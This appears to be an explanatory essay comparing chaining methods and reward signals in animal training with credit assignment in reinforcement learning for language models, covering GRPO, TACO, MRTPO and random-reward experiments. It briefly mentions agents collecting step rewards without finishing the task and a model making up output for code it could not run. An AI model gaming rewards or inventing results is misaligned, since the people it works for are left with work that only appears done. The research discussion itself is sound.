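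The order in which steps are taught determines how much practice each one gets. If every stage takes ten trials, a learner in forward chaining performs A 40 times, B 30 times, C 20 times and D 10 times. Backward chaining reverses these numbers, and in 40 trials of whole-task chaining the learner performs every step 40 times.

The order of training also affects how far each step is from the reward. Suppose each step takes three seconds and a response's weight falls with delay according to Killeen's equation, with λ = 1/8. In forward chaining, A at first comes immediately before the reward and gets the full weight. As the trainer adds B, C and D, A's weight drops to 69%, then 47%, then 32%. In backward chaining, A gets 32% from when the trainer adds it, while D always gets the full weight. These figures leave out any conditioned reinforcers between the steps, which would also strengthen the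 steps before them.

| | Forward chaining | Backward chaining | Whole-task chaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the reward comes | After the newest step, so later at each stage | After the last step throughout | After the last step throughout |
| Most practised step | The first | The last | All equally |
| Distance from a step to the reward | Grows as the trainer adds steps | Stays the same | Stays the same |
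| Where extras seem most likely to enter | At the start, and wherever the reward used to come | Close to the final reward | Around mistakes and prompts |

The last row of the table is an inference from the experiments on timing. For example, forward chaining first teaches the rat to pull the hanging chain and then go to the food cup. Once the experimenter also requires a lever press, the cup is empty after the pull. But a rat that pulls, checks the cup and then presses still gets its pellet, so the useless visit to the cup may remain in the middle of the sequence.

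Backward chaining avoids this mistake because pulling alone never produces a pellet, but it carries a different risk at the other end of the chain. If the rat happens to rear up against the wall just before it presses, then from the first day a pellet soon follows the rearing, and the rat practises rearing as much as pressing.

In whole-task chaining, the trainer's response to a mistake can add an unneeded step to the chain. If the trainer corrects the mistake and then rewards the finished sequence, the reward follows both the mistake and the correction, just as the dog's treat follows both the jump and the sit.

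### What the comparisons measured

Experiments on the methods have mostly compared how fast they teach. An online textbook page, *backward chaining*, describes a study by Cox and Boren (1965), who taught army technicians a missile procedure with 72 actions. Working backward from the last action had no advantage over starting with the first. The macaques and pigeons that learned sequences by forward chaining contradict the page's claim that backward chaining is the only way to teach animals arbitrary sequences.

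Slocum and Tiger summarise several later studies. Weiss (1978) taught college students to press six buttons in four different six-step sequences. Forward chaining led to fewer errors and faster learning. Walls and colleagues (1981) taught 22 people with mild to moderate intellectual disabilities to assemble a bicycle brake, a meat grinder and a carburettor, and found similar errors and training times for both methods. Hur and Osborne (1993) also found little difference when they taught children to make a corsage in 18 steps.

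*Ordering Behavior*, a Brazilian study of students, favoured forward chaining. It suggested that this method helped because each response earned a reward directly as the students learned it, and because people are used to learning verbal material in this order. In a review, Spooner and Spooner (1984) proposed that the best method might depend on the learner and the task. *Forward Chaining, Backward Chaining and Whole Task Practice in Motor Sequence Learning* (Schneider, 2021) still found no general guideline in earlier research on the three methods.

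Slocum and Tiger tested whether individual learners do consistently better with either backward or forward chaining. They taught four children, aged 10 to 12, sequences of movements such as touching the nose and clapping. Each child learned two sequences of each length, one by each method, and had to get each full sequence right three times in a row without help. The table gives the number of trials this took, with backward chaining first and forward chaining second.

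| Child | 3 steps | 6 steps | 9 steps | 18 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul | 20 / 32 | 39 / 52 | 78 / 78 | 147 / 155 |
| Daniel | 11 / 20 | 34 / 37 | 60 / 57 | 128 / 119 |
| Katie | 14 / 14 | 29 / 30 | 88 / 70 | 155 / 120 |
| Bella | 21 / 18 | 45 / 40 | 94 / 84 | 175 / 170 |

Forward chaining was faster in eight of the 16 comparisons and backward chaining in six, with two ties. Across all the sequences, backward chaining took 1,138 trials and forward chaining 1,096, a difference of less than 4%. Only Bella did better with the same method every time. Slocum and Tiger concluded that the two methods work about equally well.

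These comparisons counted trials, errors or training time rather than incidental behaviour, as did *Comparison of backward and forward chaining in the acquisition of play*, which used Lego models of 8 and 12 steps and a chess-piece task. Errors are the closest measure, since pressing a wrong button is an unneeded response. But an error made during learning may soon disappear, and a learner can reach perfect scores while keeping a useless movement that the experimenter doesn't count.

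Slocum and Tiger's procedure would also have kept out many unneeded steps. A child who paused for more than a second between mastered steps earned no reward on that attempt, which left little time for extra movements. The children also earned nothing for a correct performance that followed a demonstration, so the teacher did not reward a mistake together with its correction. In both methods, the teacher guided the child's body through the steps they had not yet learned before handing over a toy. In forward chaining, the teacher praised the child straight after the newest step but always gave the toy at the end of the whole sequence. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about forward chaining in which the main reward moves from step to step.

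### Traces of the training route

There is better evidence that a single response can keep features from earlier in its training. Stokes and Balsam (1991) rewarded rats for selected approximations to a bar press and found that these had lasting effects on the form of the finished press. A rat can press a bar in many ways, so a movement that earned food earlier in training can remain part of the press after the experimenter stops requiring it.

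Reward can also narrow a learner's behaviour when many alternatives would work equally well. Barry Schwartz showed this with pigeons in 1980 and with college students in 1982. In the student experiment, as Heltzer and Vyse describe it, pressing each of two keys four times in any order earned a reward, so 70 different sequences worked. Each student settled on one main sequence, and most later said it was the only one that worked.

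Every successful sequence needed all eight presses, so none was surplus. Only the particular order was unnecessary. But in a task that allows extra steps, the same narrowing to one routine could preserve one, because a learner that always repeats the full routine never finds out what happens when it leaves a step out.

Heltzer and Vyse then tested whether unreliable rewards make false beliefs more likely. They gave 24 students a similar task, in which key presses moved a circle through a grid from the top left corner to the bottom right. One group earned a point for every arrival, another for every second arrival, and a third for a random half of arrivals. Heltzer and Vyse asked the students to work out how to earn points rather than collect as many as possible.

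Six of the eight students with random points described rules that did not exist, such as having to follow a particular path, compared with three of the 16 students in the other two groups. The random group earned about as many points as the group rewarded on every second arrival, so the unpredictability of the points probably mattered more than their number. But the three groups did not differ measurably in how varied their key presses were, either in the number of sequences they used or in how often they repeated their favourite.

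Repetition also had a different effect here than in Schwartz's experiment. In the random group, only the two students who repeated one sequence most did not invent a rule. Because they kept the sequence the same, they could see that it was rewarded only some of the time. Someone who repeats a sequence can therefore learn that its reward is random, but if the full sequence is rewarded every time, repeating it cannot show them that a step is unnecessary.

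A child in Slocum and Tiger's study gave a similar reason for not trying alternatives. Children later picked a coloured card to choose how they would learn the next sequence. Paul picked the purple card, for forward chaining, seven times in a row, although backward chaining would have earned him the same toy. "Why would I switch to another color if I get my toy with purple?" he asked. Slocum and Tiger doubted that he preferred forward chaining, and thought that the toy had strengthened his first successful choice.

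## What do clicks, tokens and other reward signals teach by themselves?

A rat working through a four-step chain gets one pellet at the end, but it encounters three signals on the way. If those signals are conditioned reinforcers, each can strengthen whatever the rat was doing just before the signal appeared. Skinner raised this possibility in the last paragraph of his 1948 paper, writing that a discriminative stimulus has reinforcing value and so can set up superstitions of its own. In experiments that presented such a signal about once a minute, pigeons often began to turn, twist, flap their wings or peck near the signal. Skinner thought these habits unmistakably arose by accident, but he gave no counts and noted that many were short-lived.

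Early in a chain, a signal could strengthen a stray movement more than the food does. Suppose each step takes three seconds and the rat makes a stray movement one second before the first signal and ten seconds before the pellet. On Killeen's curve with λ = 1/8, the pellet has 29% of its full effect on this movement, and the signal has 88% of its own. If we assume the signal is worth half as much as the pellet, it adds 44%, which is more than the pellet does. The same arithmetic would apply to any system that rewards steps, including the process reward models that score a language model's intermediate work.

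### What a click does

Skinner had shown how a sound can come to work as a reward. *What's in a Click?* (Pfaller-Sadovsky, Hurtado-Parrado and colleagues, 2020) describes how rats heard a click followed by food, and later learned to press a lever that produced only the click. Each click without food weakened the link between the two, so the click could not go on teaching indefinitely. In 1951 Skinner recommended the method to the public in *Scientific American*. A magazine reporter then brought him a Dalmatian and asked him to make it run up a wall. He had it jumping up the wall within 20 minutes, using a camera flash as the signal.

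Trainers can click sooner than they can deliver food. They credit the click with three functions, which Dorey and Cox (2018), in *Function matters*, compare with laboratory research:

- As a conditioned reinforcer, the click itself strengthens the response.
- As a marker, it makes a response stand out in memory, so that the animal connects the later food with that response and not with whatever it did in between.
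- As a bridge, it fills the gap between the response and the food.

In a chain, a signal can also cue the next step, as the light above the lever does. Researchers disagree about whether the signal or the response it cues has the value.

A badly timed click should strengthen the wrong movement even without food if clicks reinforce behaviour, but only when food follows if they just mark it. In laboratory studies, markers are surprising events with no link to reward, and they improve learning about delayed food even though they follow both right and wrong responses. Many trainers give food after every click, including accidental ones, to keep the click reliable. The wrong movement is then followed by both a click and food, so trainers rarely see whether the click alone would have strengthened it.

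Dorey and Cox concluded that no published study had shown a clicker to be a conditioned reinforcer in animal training. An experiment with 48 horses came close to showing this for a buzzer. The horses learned to press a lever for grain, with or without the buzzer, and the experimenters then used the buzzer to teach them to press a flap. The horses that had heard the buzzer with grain pressed the flap more, but pushing a flap with the nose is nearly the same movement as pushing a lever, so the old habit may have carried over. In another experiment, dogs that still heard clicks after the food had stopped kept touching a cone for longer than dogs that heard nothing. The clicks may have kept reinforcing the touches, or they may have made the session sound enough like training that the dogs took longer to notice that the food had stopped. Laboratory experiments that separate marking from conditioned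 reinforcement do suggest that a signal's closeness to food matters most, which favours conditioned reinforcement.

### How much signals help

An immediate signal can greatly speed up learning when the food comes late. *Clicker Training Accelerates Learning of Complex Behaviors but Reduces Discriminative Abilities* (Paredes-Ramos, Diaz-Morales and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which rats had to learn which of two alternatives led to food. Rats that got an immediate signal of the coming reward learned in about 20 trials, while those that waited five seconds without a signal needed a median of 580.

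The advantage mostly disappears when food follows the response at once. Dorey and Cox found five controlled studies of clickers or similar signals in animal training, and in four of them the signal did not speed up learning. In one of the four, 60 horses learned to touch a traffic cone, and in another, dogs learned the same task. In the fifth study, dwarf goats learned to choose shapes on a touch screen faster with the signal, but they also heard a different tone after each mistake, which may explain why they learned faster. All these tasks were fairly simple, and the food came promptly. Trainers are more likely to need a click when an animal is across a field or halfway through a sequence.

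Pfaller-Sadovsky and colleagues reviewed 34 studies and could pool six of them, which covered 23 dogs, horses and goats. They measured the effect with Tau-U, an index that compares each animal's scores before and during training. It is 1 if every score during training is better than every score before it, and close to 0 if the two sets overlap completely. The pooled value was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.89. Because the comparison was with a period of no training, this result shows that training with a click and food works, but not how much of the improvement came from the click.

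The review also shows that in 68% of the studies, the researchers did not clearly state the delay between the response and the signal, and in 59% they did not state the delay between the signal and the food. Anyone looking for accidental strengthening in this literature would need both delays.

Paredes-Ramos and colleagues tested a more complicated behaviour. They taught 20 miniature piglets to fetch an object, using a click for one group and the words "very good" for the other. Both groups got a piece of biscuit one second after the signal. The training had ten steps, from paying attention to the trainer to fetching on command. The clicker group needed fewer repetitions overall, because it learned faster on the four steps that involved taking the object in the mouth, holding it, and turning with it toward the trainer. The groups did about equally well on the other six. A click is shorter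 than a phrase, so it can mark a brief movement more precisely. The piglets had also heard people talk since birth, which may have made the words less distinctive.

The researchers then ran 15 choice tests. In each, a piglet earned a reward for fetching a new object and then had six trials in which that object lay beside an unfamiliar one. The voice group chose correctly more often than the clicker group. Paredes-Ramos and colleagues suggest that the clicker piglets rushed to repeat the fetch instead of inspecting the objects. If so, the click had strengthened fetching in general, including fetches of the wrong object. Another possible explanation is that the voice group had more practice with different objects before the tests, since those piglets needed more repetitions and the trainer changed the objects from session to session. The experiment had no group without a signal, so it cannot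 show whether the click made discrimination worse or the words made it better.

### Coins that animals would not put down

Besides affecting the behaviour that came before it, a reward signal can become the target of new behaviour, especially when it is an object. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes several cases from the Brelands' company, which had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species for shows, fairs and advertisements.

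Trainers taught a raccoon to pick up a coin for food and then required it to drop the coin into a metal box. The raccoon rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it out again and clutched it for several seconds before letting go. When the task required two coins, it rubbed them together and dipped them into the box, sometimes for minutes. The rubbing increased even though it earned no food, and they gave up on the display.

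Pigs had to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five for each reward. At first they ran back and forth quickly. Over weeks or months, pig after pig began dropping the coins on the way, pushing them along the ground with its snout and tossing them in the air. Eventually a pig needed about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and earned too little food in a day. Making the pigs hungrier made the problem worse.

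Accidental reinforcement could explain part of this. The raccoon and the pigs eventually deposited their coins, so food followed the rubbing and rooting, just as a treat follows the dog's jump and sit. But depositing a coin at once brings food sooner, which should strengthen immediate deposits more. The pigs had also deposited coins without rooting for weeks before the rooting took over. Accidental reinforcement might explain how such a habit starts, but it does not explain why the habit replaced one that brought food sooner.

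Two cases with chickens are even harder to explain as accidents. In one display, a chicken pulled a loop to release a plastic capsule, which rolled down a slide, and then earned food by pecking the capsule off the end. About a fifth of the chickens began to grab the capsules, drag them into the cage and pound them on the floor. This brought no food, yet some of these birds did it with more than half of their capsules. The chickens had pecked normally while the trainers placed the capsules by hand, and the grabbing and pounding almost always began after the capsules started to roll.

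In the other display, chickens swung a toy bat by pulling a loop and got food if the ball reached the back fence. A cage kept them away from the ball. When the trainers removed the cage to take photographs, the birds chased the ball around the field and pecked it in every direction. They had never been able to touch it before, so no reward could have strengthened the chasing or pecking.

Breland and Breland called the pattern instinctive drift, meaning learned behaviour drifts toward the species' natural ways of getting food. Raccoons may rub a crayfish to remove its shell, pigs root in the ground, and chickens pound seed pods and insects. They accepted superstition as a possible explanation in only one case, a chicken that had to stand on a platform for about 15 seconds. More than half of the birds trained this way scratched at the platform while they waited, and a performing bird could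 make over 10,000 unneeded scratches in a day. Even so, chickens often scratch before they eat.

These are trainers' observations, picked from a larger number of failures and made without control groups. Instinctive drift is also more a description than a mechanism. It does not explain why the animals directed their food-getting behaviour at the coins, or why the pigs took weeks to start doing so.

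### Pecking that cancels the food

*Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* (Lewon and Domjan, 2026) describes how Brown and Jenkins lit a key shortly before giving pigeons grain, whatever the birds did. Of 70 pigeons, 68 pecked the key within 160 trials, and most first pecked it between trials 20 and 40. Pigeons did not reliably peck if the light and the grain came at unrelated times, or if the grain came first. Accidental reinforcement cannot explain the first peck, because a reward can strengthen a response only after the animal has made it.

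Reward could still explain later pecks, since grain followed each one. *Auto-Maintenance in the Pigeon* (Williams and Williams, 1969) removed that possibility. The key lit up for six seconds before the grain arrived, but a peck turned off the light and cancelled the grain on that trial. Ten birds worked under this rule from the start, so grain never followed their pecks. All ten still began pecking, and nine persisted. Other birds, whose pecks had been rewarded before the rule took effect, pecked slightly less under it but continued for more than 1,000 trials.

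In *The Role Of Positive Conditioned Reinforcement In The Maintenance Of Keypecking*, Schwartz tested whether pigeons pecked because turning off the light had become a conditioned reinforcer, since grain usually came when the light went off. The pigeons still pecked on 50% to 66% of trials when a peck cancelled the grain but left the light on.

The pigeons' pecking also depended on what the light signalled. In *Maintenance Of Keypecking In Pigeons By A Food Avoidance* (1973), one key colour signalled food and another signalled a shock, and a peck would prevent either. The pigeons pecked the food key and so lost the food, but they left the shock key alone, although a peck would have prevented the shock.

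Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another and starts to respond to the predictor, explains the pecking. The light predicts the food, and the peck does not have to produce anything. The form of the response supports this explanation because it depends on the type of reward, which we would not expect of an accidental habit. Lewon and Domjan describe rats that had a lever slide into their cage shortly before a reward. The rats licked and gnawed the lever when the reward was food, but mostly sniffed and pawed it when the reward was pleasant brain stimulation.

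The same mechanism could also explain the behaviour with coins and capsules. Each deposit paired the coin with food, so over weeks of training the pig would become increasingly likely to treat the coin as food. Greater hunger would strengthen this tendency, as Breland and Breland observed. Staddon and Simmelhag also proposed a single explanation for both instinctive drift and key pecking.

### Why consequences do not simply win

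In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams gave the same pigeons a red key, on which pecks cancelled the grain, and a white key, on which pecks did not affect the grain. They matched how often grain came on the two keys. The cancelling rule affected the birds' behaviour but did not eliminate pecking.

Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014), in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, reproduced this conflict in an RL model with two learning systems. One system learns where each action leads, so it can work out that pecking forfeits the food. The other attaches value to features of the scene, such as the light, and favours actions directed at valuable features. The model combines them in a weighted sum, which can be written as

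score = (1 − ω) × advantage + ω × value of the feature

where ω is the weight on the second system. The advantage here compares an action with the best one available. Suppose the food is worth 1 and the light has acquired a value of 0.8. Holding back is the best action, so its advantage is 0, and in this model it gets no bonus from the light. Pecking has an advantage of −1. With ω at 0.9, pecking scores −0.1 + 0.72 = 0.62 and the bird will usually peck. With ω at 0.2, pecking scores −0.8 + 0.16 = −0.64 and the bird will usually hold back.

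The light can keep its value even though pecking cancels the food, because food still follows the light on trials when the bird doesn't peck. Those trials restore the light's attraction, which makes it hard for the bird to keep from pecking.

Differences in ω may also explain why Sanabria and colleagues saw much less persistent pecking than Williams and Williams had in a similar, earlier experiment. Lesaint and colleagues matched both results by giving the simulated birds different weights. However, they tuned the model by hand to the general pattern, and the experimental procedures also differed. In the later experiment, the light stayed on for a fixed time after a peck.

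### Objects and sounds

A signal can therefore add unneeded behaviour to a chain in two ways. It may strengthen a movement that happens to come before it, which could be almost any movement the animal was already inclined to make. After it appears, it can also prompt behaviour directed at the signal itself, which tends to resemble the way the species handles the reward. Better timing of the signal should reduce accidental strengthening, but it would not have stopped the pigs from rooting their coins. Skinner's list of superstitions probably includes both kinds of behaviour, since pecking near the signal is what Pavlovian conditioning would produce.

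A click gives the animal nothing to handle, so it may be less likely than a token to teach incidental behaviour. Lewon and Domjan describe an experiment by Cleland and Davey in which rats approached a light that signalled food, but went to the food cup when the signal was a clicking sound. Going to the food could still disrupt a chain if the next step is somewhere else. For example, a dog that turns to the trainer's treat pouch at every click has to turn back before it can continue. Pfaller-Sadovsky and colleagues suspected that such responses depend on where the signal and food are placed, but 53% of the studies they reviewed reported neither where the trainer stood nor where the food was.

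## How does a reinforcement learning algorithm come to credit useless actions?

Reinforcement learning algorithms usually credit every action that came before a reward, including actions that did nothing to cause it. Over many attempts these accidental credits tend to cancel out, so the algorithm should not favour a useless action in the long run. It can still learn a useless habit if something prevents the credits from cancelling.

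### Credit for every earlier action

A policy-gradient method adjusts the policy's parameters, the numbers that determine how probable each action is. After an attempt, it makes this update:

change in θ = α × Σₜ Aₜ × ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, α is the learning rate, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took at step *t*. Moving the parameters in the direction ∇ log π makes that action more probable. Aₜ is the credit for the action, which in the simplest version is the return from that step onward. Suppose an agent in the key-door task turns in a circle, takes the key, opens the door and reaches the goal. All four actions have a positive return, so the update pushes up the probability of each.

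The agent also makes attempts in which it doesn't circle, and rewarding these makes circling less likely. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives the size of each effect for a policy that assigns every action a score and turns the scores into probabilities. If circling has probability *p* and the credit is *A*, an attempt with circling raises circling's score by *A*(1 − *p*), and an attempt without it lowers that score by *Ap*. Suppose the agent circles 20% of the time and earns a reward of 1 either way. One attempt in five raises the score by 0.8 and the other four lower it by 0.2 each, so the average change is zero.

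He and colleagues also describe an ideal way to assign credit, which compares an action's original probability with its probability once the outcome is known. If circling is just as common in successful attempts as in all attempts, these probabilities are equal and circling deserves no credit. Making this comparison for a language model would require generating many extra continuations from each point or using a second model, so practical methods use cruder estimates.

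Some agents update after every step instead of waiting for the attempt to end. They can keep an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent actions:

*e* ← γλ*e* + ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

θ ← θ + αδ*e*

The trace is *e*, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly it fades. The error δ measures how much better the latest step turned out than the value function predicted. With γ and λ both at 0.9, the trace keeps 81% of its strength at each step. When an unexpected reward arrives, the last action gets full credit, the one before it gets 81%, and the action five steps before the last gets 35%. Credit falls with time before the reward, much like Killeen's delay gradient for animals. Once the value function predicts the reward exactly, δ is zero and the reward no longer strengthens any action.

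### One score for the whole attempt

In a language model, each action is a token, a word or part of a word that the model adds to its answer. (These tokens are unrelated to the ones that animals exchange for food.) Many developers train models on problems with checkable answers, giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A common algorithm for this is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. The model attempts the same problem several times, and GRPO gives each attempt the advantage

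*A* = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The algorithm applies the same number to every token of the attempt, so a sound calculation, a mistake that the model later corrected and a sentence of filler all get the same credit.

*Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when rewards only mark attempts as right or wrong, a group has only two possible advantages, one for correct attempts and one for wrong ones. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is 2.65 and that of each failure is −0.38. The algorithm therefore reinforces every action in a rare success especially strongly, including any useless ones.

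Suppose a model makes four attempts at a problem. Attempts 1 and 2 contain a useless habit, such as restating the question in a table, and attempts 3 and 4 do not. Two of the four succeed, and the habit does not affect which ones. The mean and standard deviation of the reward are both 0.5, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure has an advantage of −1.

Each attempt with the habit pushes its score by *A*(1 − *p*), and each attempt without it by −*Ap*. The advantages in a group always sum to zero, so the terms containing *p* cancel. What remains is the sum of the advantages of the attempts that contain the habit. There are six equally likely ways for two of the four attempts to succeed:

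| Successful attempts | Advantage of attempt 1 | Advantage of attempt 2 | Push on the habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| 1 and 3 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 and 4 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| 2 and 4 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

One arrangement reinforces the habit, one discourages it and four have no effect on it, so the expected effect is zero. If all four attempts succeed, or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the rewards produce no update, as *ExTra* (2026) shows. So if a model always succeeds while making its table, the rewards don't train it to stop making the table.

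### How a habit survives the averaging

Even when the expected push is zero, the habit can move far by chance. In a third of the arrangements above, it moves by two units, and over many groups these movements form a random walk. After 100 such groups, the typical distance from the starting point is about 11.5 units, equal to nearly six uncancelled pushes in one direction. Larger groups reduce the problem. If half the attempts contain the habit and half succeed, the typical push per attempt is 0.29 in a group of four and 0.13 in a group of 16. The *Roller Champions* developers enlarged their batches for the same reason.

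A chance lead can reinforce itself. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) trained a very simple policy that chose among 20 outputs, three of them correct. The three correct outputs began with equal probability, and the reward did not favour any of them over the others. In all five runs, GRPO concentrated on a single correct output. It was the same output in three runs and a different one in each of the other two, so chance determined which one it was. When one correct output started with a lead, GRPO concentrated on that output every time.

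The explanation is that a common output appears in more attempts and so collects more credit. For two correct outputs with probabilities π₁ and π₂, the expected change in the logarithm of their ratio is

η × *A*⁺ × *K* × (π₁ − π₂)

where η is the learning rate, *A*⁺ is the advantage of a correct attempt and *K* is the number of attempts in the group. The wider the gap, the faster it grows. An output that becomes rare also loses its chance to recover. With eight attempts per group, an output with a probability of 1% has only about an 8% chance of appearing in the group, and it earns no credit when it doesn't appear.

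This result differs from the four-attempt example, where the expected push was zero, because in that example the habit is a separate choice, whereas in this experiment each complete output had its own score. A useless habit that is part of one complete solution therefore becomes more or less likely along with that solution. A language model probably falls between these two cases, because it chooses token by token but can also treat a familiar solution much like a unit.

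Once a habit is nearly certain, further updates hardly change it. At a probability of 99%, a failed attempt with an advantage of −1 lowers the habit's score by only 0.01. Attempts without the habit would change the score more, but they are rare. A related effect appeared when He and colleagues trained a model only on the tokens it was already fairly sure of in successful attempts. The model needed 5.5 times as many steps to reach the same average accuracy as one trained on the uncertain tokens in successful attempts, and its answers became less varied.

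A habit can also gain credit because it correlates with success, but some correlations have no net effect. Suppose the agent in the key-door task sometimes circles after taking the key. Attempts with circling succeed more often than average because the agent always has the key in them. But attempts in which it takes the key and doesn't circle succeed equally often, and on average their credit makes circling less likely by the same amount. Circling becomes more likely on average if it changes what the agent does next in a way that helps it succeed, for example if the agent happens to finish facing the door and has learned to walk forward. The task doesn't require circling, but it helps this agent, much as a pigeon's waiting routine can keep it from pecking too soon.

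Finally, a useless habit may share parameters with a useful behaviour. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, calculated how an update on one attempt changes the probability of another:

change in log-probability of attempt *i* ≈ η × *Aⱼ* × *Kᵢⱼ*

*Aⱼ* is the advantage of attempt *j*, which produced the update. *Kᵢⱼ* measures how far attempts *i* and *j* push the parameters in the same direction. When *Kᵢⱼ* is positive, rewarding attempt *j* also makes attempt *i* more probable. Among correct solutions to mathematics problems, Huang and colleagues found much more overlap between those that used the same method than between those that used different methods.

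The same mechanism could strengthen a habit even in updates on attempts that don't contain it. If the parameters that make a model write out its working also make it restate the question, rewarding the working will produce more restating. Larger groups would not average this effect away, because the working is actually useful. Huang and colleagues measured overlap between whole solutions, so applying their finding to a single useless habit is an inference.

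### Mistakes that earn credit

Uniform credit also rewards errors that occur in correct answers. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026) call this positive-credit contamination in *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*. They had Claude Opus 5.5 mark local errors in attempts with a positive advantage during the first 50 GRPO updates of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small language model. At each checkpoint they examined, the marked errors contained between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens, all of which received the same positive credit as the sound reasoning around them. These figures are counts rather than rates, and they don't show that the credit made the errors more common.

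In one example, a larger model, Qwen3-4B-Base, began its answer to a geometry problem with an unnecessary table, a broken formula, some Korean text and the word "Daisy" before reaching the correct result. The attempt's advantage was 2.6458, the value that the only success in a group of eight would get.

Lou and colleagues measured how much uniform credit impairs learning, using an artificial task in which the best actions were known. At each step the agent chose among 100,000 actions, a few of which earned a reward of 1. One version of the algorithm gave every step the advantage of the whole attempt, and the other credited each step with its own reward. The second version worked better in every setting, and by a wider margin when attempts were longer, good actions were scarcer or groups were smaller. Longer attempts include more unrelated actions that share the credit, and with smaller groups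 there are fewer attempts to average over.

The comparison favours step-level credit because each step had its own known reward. In most reasoning problems, nobody knows what each step is worth. Rewarding steps directly also causes problems when an agent can collect those rewards without finishing the task.

Their correction, TACO, instead looks for tokens that the model itself considered very unlikely. A low probability is not suspicious on its own, since a model may have many reasonable ways to continue. TACO therefore sets a threshold that depends on the model's uncertainty:

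threshold = *a* × e^(−*H*)

*H* is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are, and *a* is a constant that Lou and colleagues set to 0.01. If the model is certain what comes next, the threshold is 1%. If it has 20 equally likely options, the threshold falls to 0.05%. When a token in a successful attempt has a probability *p* below the threshold, TACO multiplies its credit by

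weight = 1 − 0.9 × (1 − *p*/threshold)

A token at half the threshold keeps 55% of its credit, and one at a tenth keeps 19%. No token loses all its credit, because a rare choice may be useful. TACO leaves penalties in failed attempts unchanged.

Lou and colleagues tested TACO on four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. Average accuracy across eight mathematics and science benchmarks was 2.2 to 3.2 percentage points higher than with GRPO. In their analysis, TACO reduced the credit of only about 1.9% of the tokens in successful attempts. The choice of tokens mattered, since average accuracy on Qwen3-1.7B-Base was 31.7% with TACO but 27.0% when they reduced the credit of randomly chosen tokens at the same rate and strength.

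TACO could keep a rare, accidental action from becoming a habit, but it would do little about an established one, because it reduces credit only for actions that are unusual for the model. If a model restates the question in 20% of its attempts, the first token of the restatement is far above the threshold and keeps its full credit.

### Credit for the wrong property

Developers often reward several properties of the same answer. A model that turns questions into database queries might get one reward for the right format, another for a query that runs and a third for a query that returns the correct result. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that each reward also credits tokens that did not affect it.

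In one of their examples, a database query has the right format and runs, but selects the wrong column. Suppose the advantages are +1 for format, +1 for running and −1 for the result. A method that adds these and assigns the total to every token gives each one +1, including the name of the wrong column. Training then makes the error more likely, even though one of the rewards correctly penalised it.

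Their method, MRTPO, estimates which tokens each reward concerns. It runs the finished answer through the model twice, with prompts that differ only in the information used to check that reward, such as an error message or a reference query. A token counts as relevant if this information changes the model's prediction at that point. The weight of a token for a given reward is then

weight = 0.5 + 0.5 × (token's relevance ÷ average relevance)

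A token with five times the average relevance gets three times an even share, and a token with no relevance gets half an even share. The penalty for a wrong result can therefore fall mainly on the column name, while most of the format credit goes to other tokens.

Zhai and colleagues compared MRTPO with GDPO, which calculates the same advantage for each reward but spreads it evenly across an answer's tokens. On database queries, MRTPO's average accuracy was 1.3 points higher than GDPO's for one model and 1.6 points higher for another. The gains were larger on IFBench, a test of following instructions, at 2.4 and 3.2 points. Training for that test used 5 to 13 rewards per prompt, so if credit were spread evenly, most of a token's credit would have come from unrelated rewards. MRTPO no longer outperformed GDPO when the researchers shuffled its weights among the tokens of each answer.

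With the smaller of the two query models, MRTPO's answers became 40% shorter than GDPO's. Zhai and colleagues think this is because MRTPO gives less of the credit for a correct result to reasoning that does not affect the query. They did not test separately whether the missing text was useless, but MRTPO was also more accurate than GDPO.

### Rewards at random

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment on language models that resembles Skinner's with pigeons. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems, but gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability. Accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points.

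Random rewards also strengthened the model's habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before training, it did this in 65% of answers, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. After training with random rewards, it did so in as many as 95.6%. The rewards could not have favoured code, because they did not depend on what the model wrote.

Shao and colleagues traced the effect to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one round of updates can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token at 50% can rise to 60%, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. They argued that this favours whatever the model already tends to do. When they removed clipping, they did not see the same steady increase in code, and runs with different random seeds gained or lost accuracy by chance, much like the random walk in the four-attempt example.

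Chen, Li and colleagues dispute this explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025). They proved that random rewards give advantages symmetric around zero, and derived limits on the effect of clipping that show it is too small to serve as a learning signal. In their analysis, clipping makes the model's choices less varied, which does not by itself improve accuracy. They suggest that accurate models gain more often because they produce fewer wrong answers for random rewards to strengthen. They also found gains in Llama and QwQ models, whereas Shao and colleagues had found little or no gain in most models outside the Qwen family.

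Another possibility is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen the test problems before. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, reports that the model could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. The review leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping.

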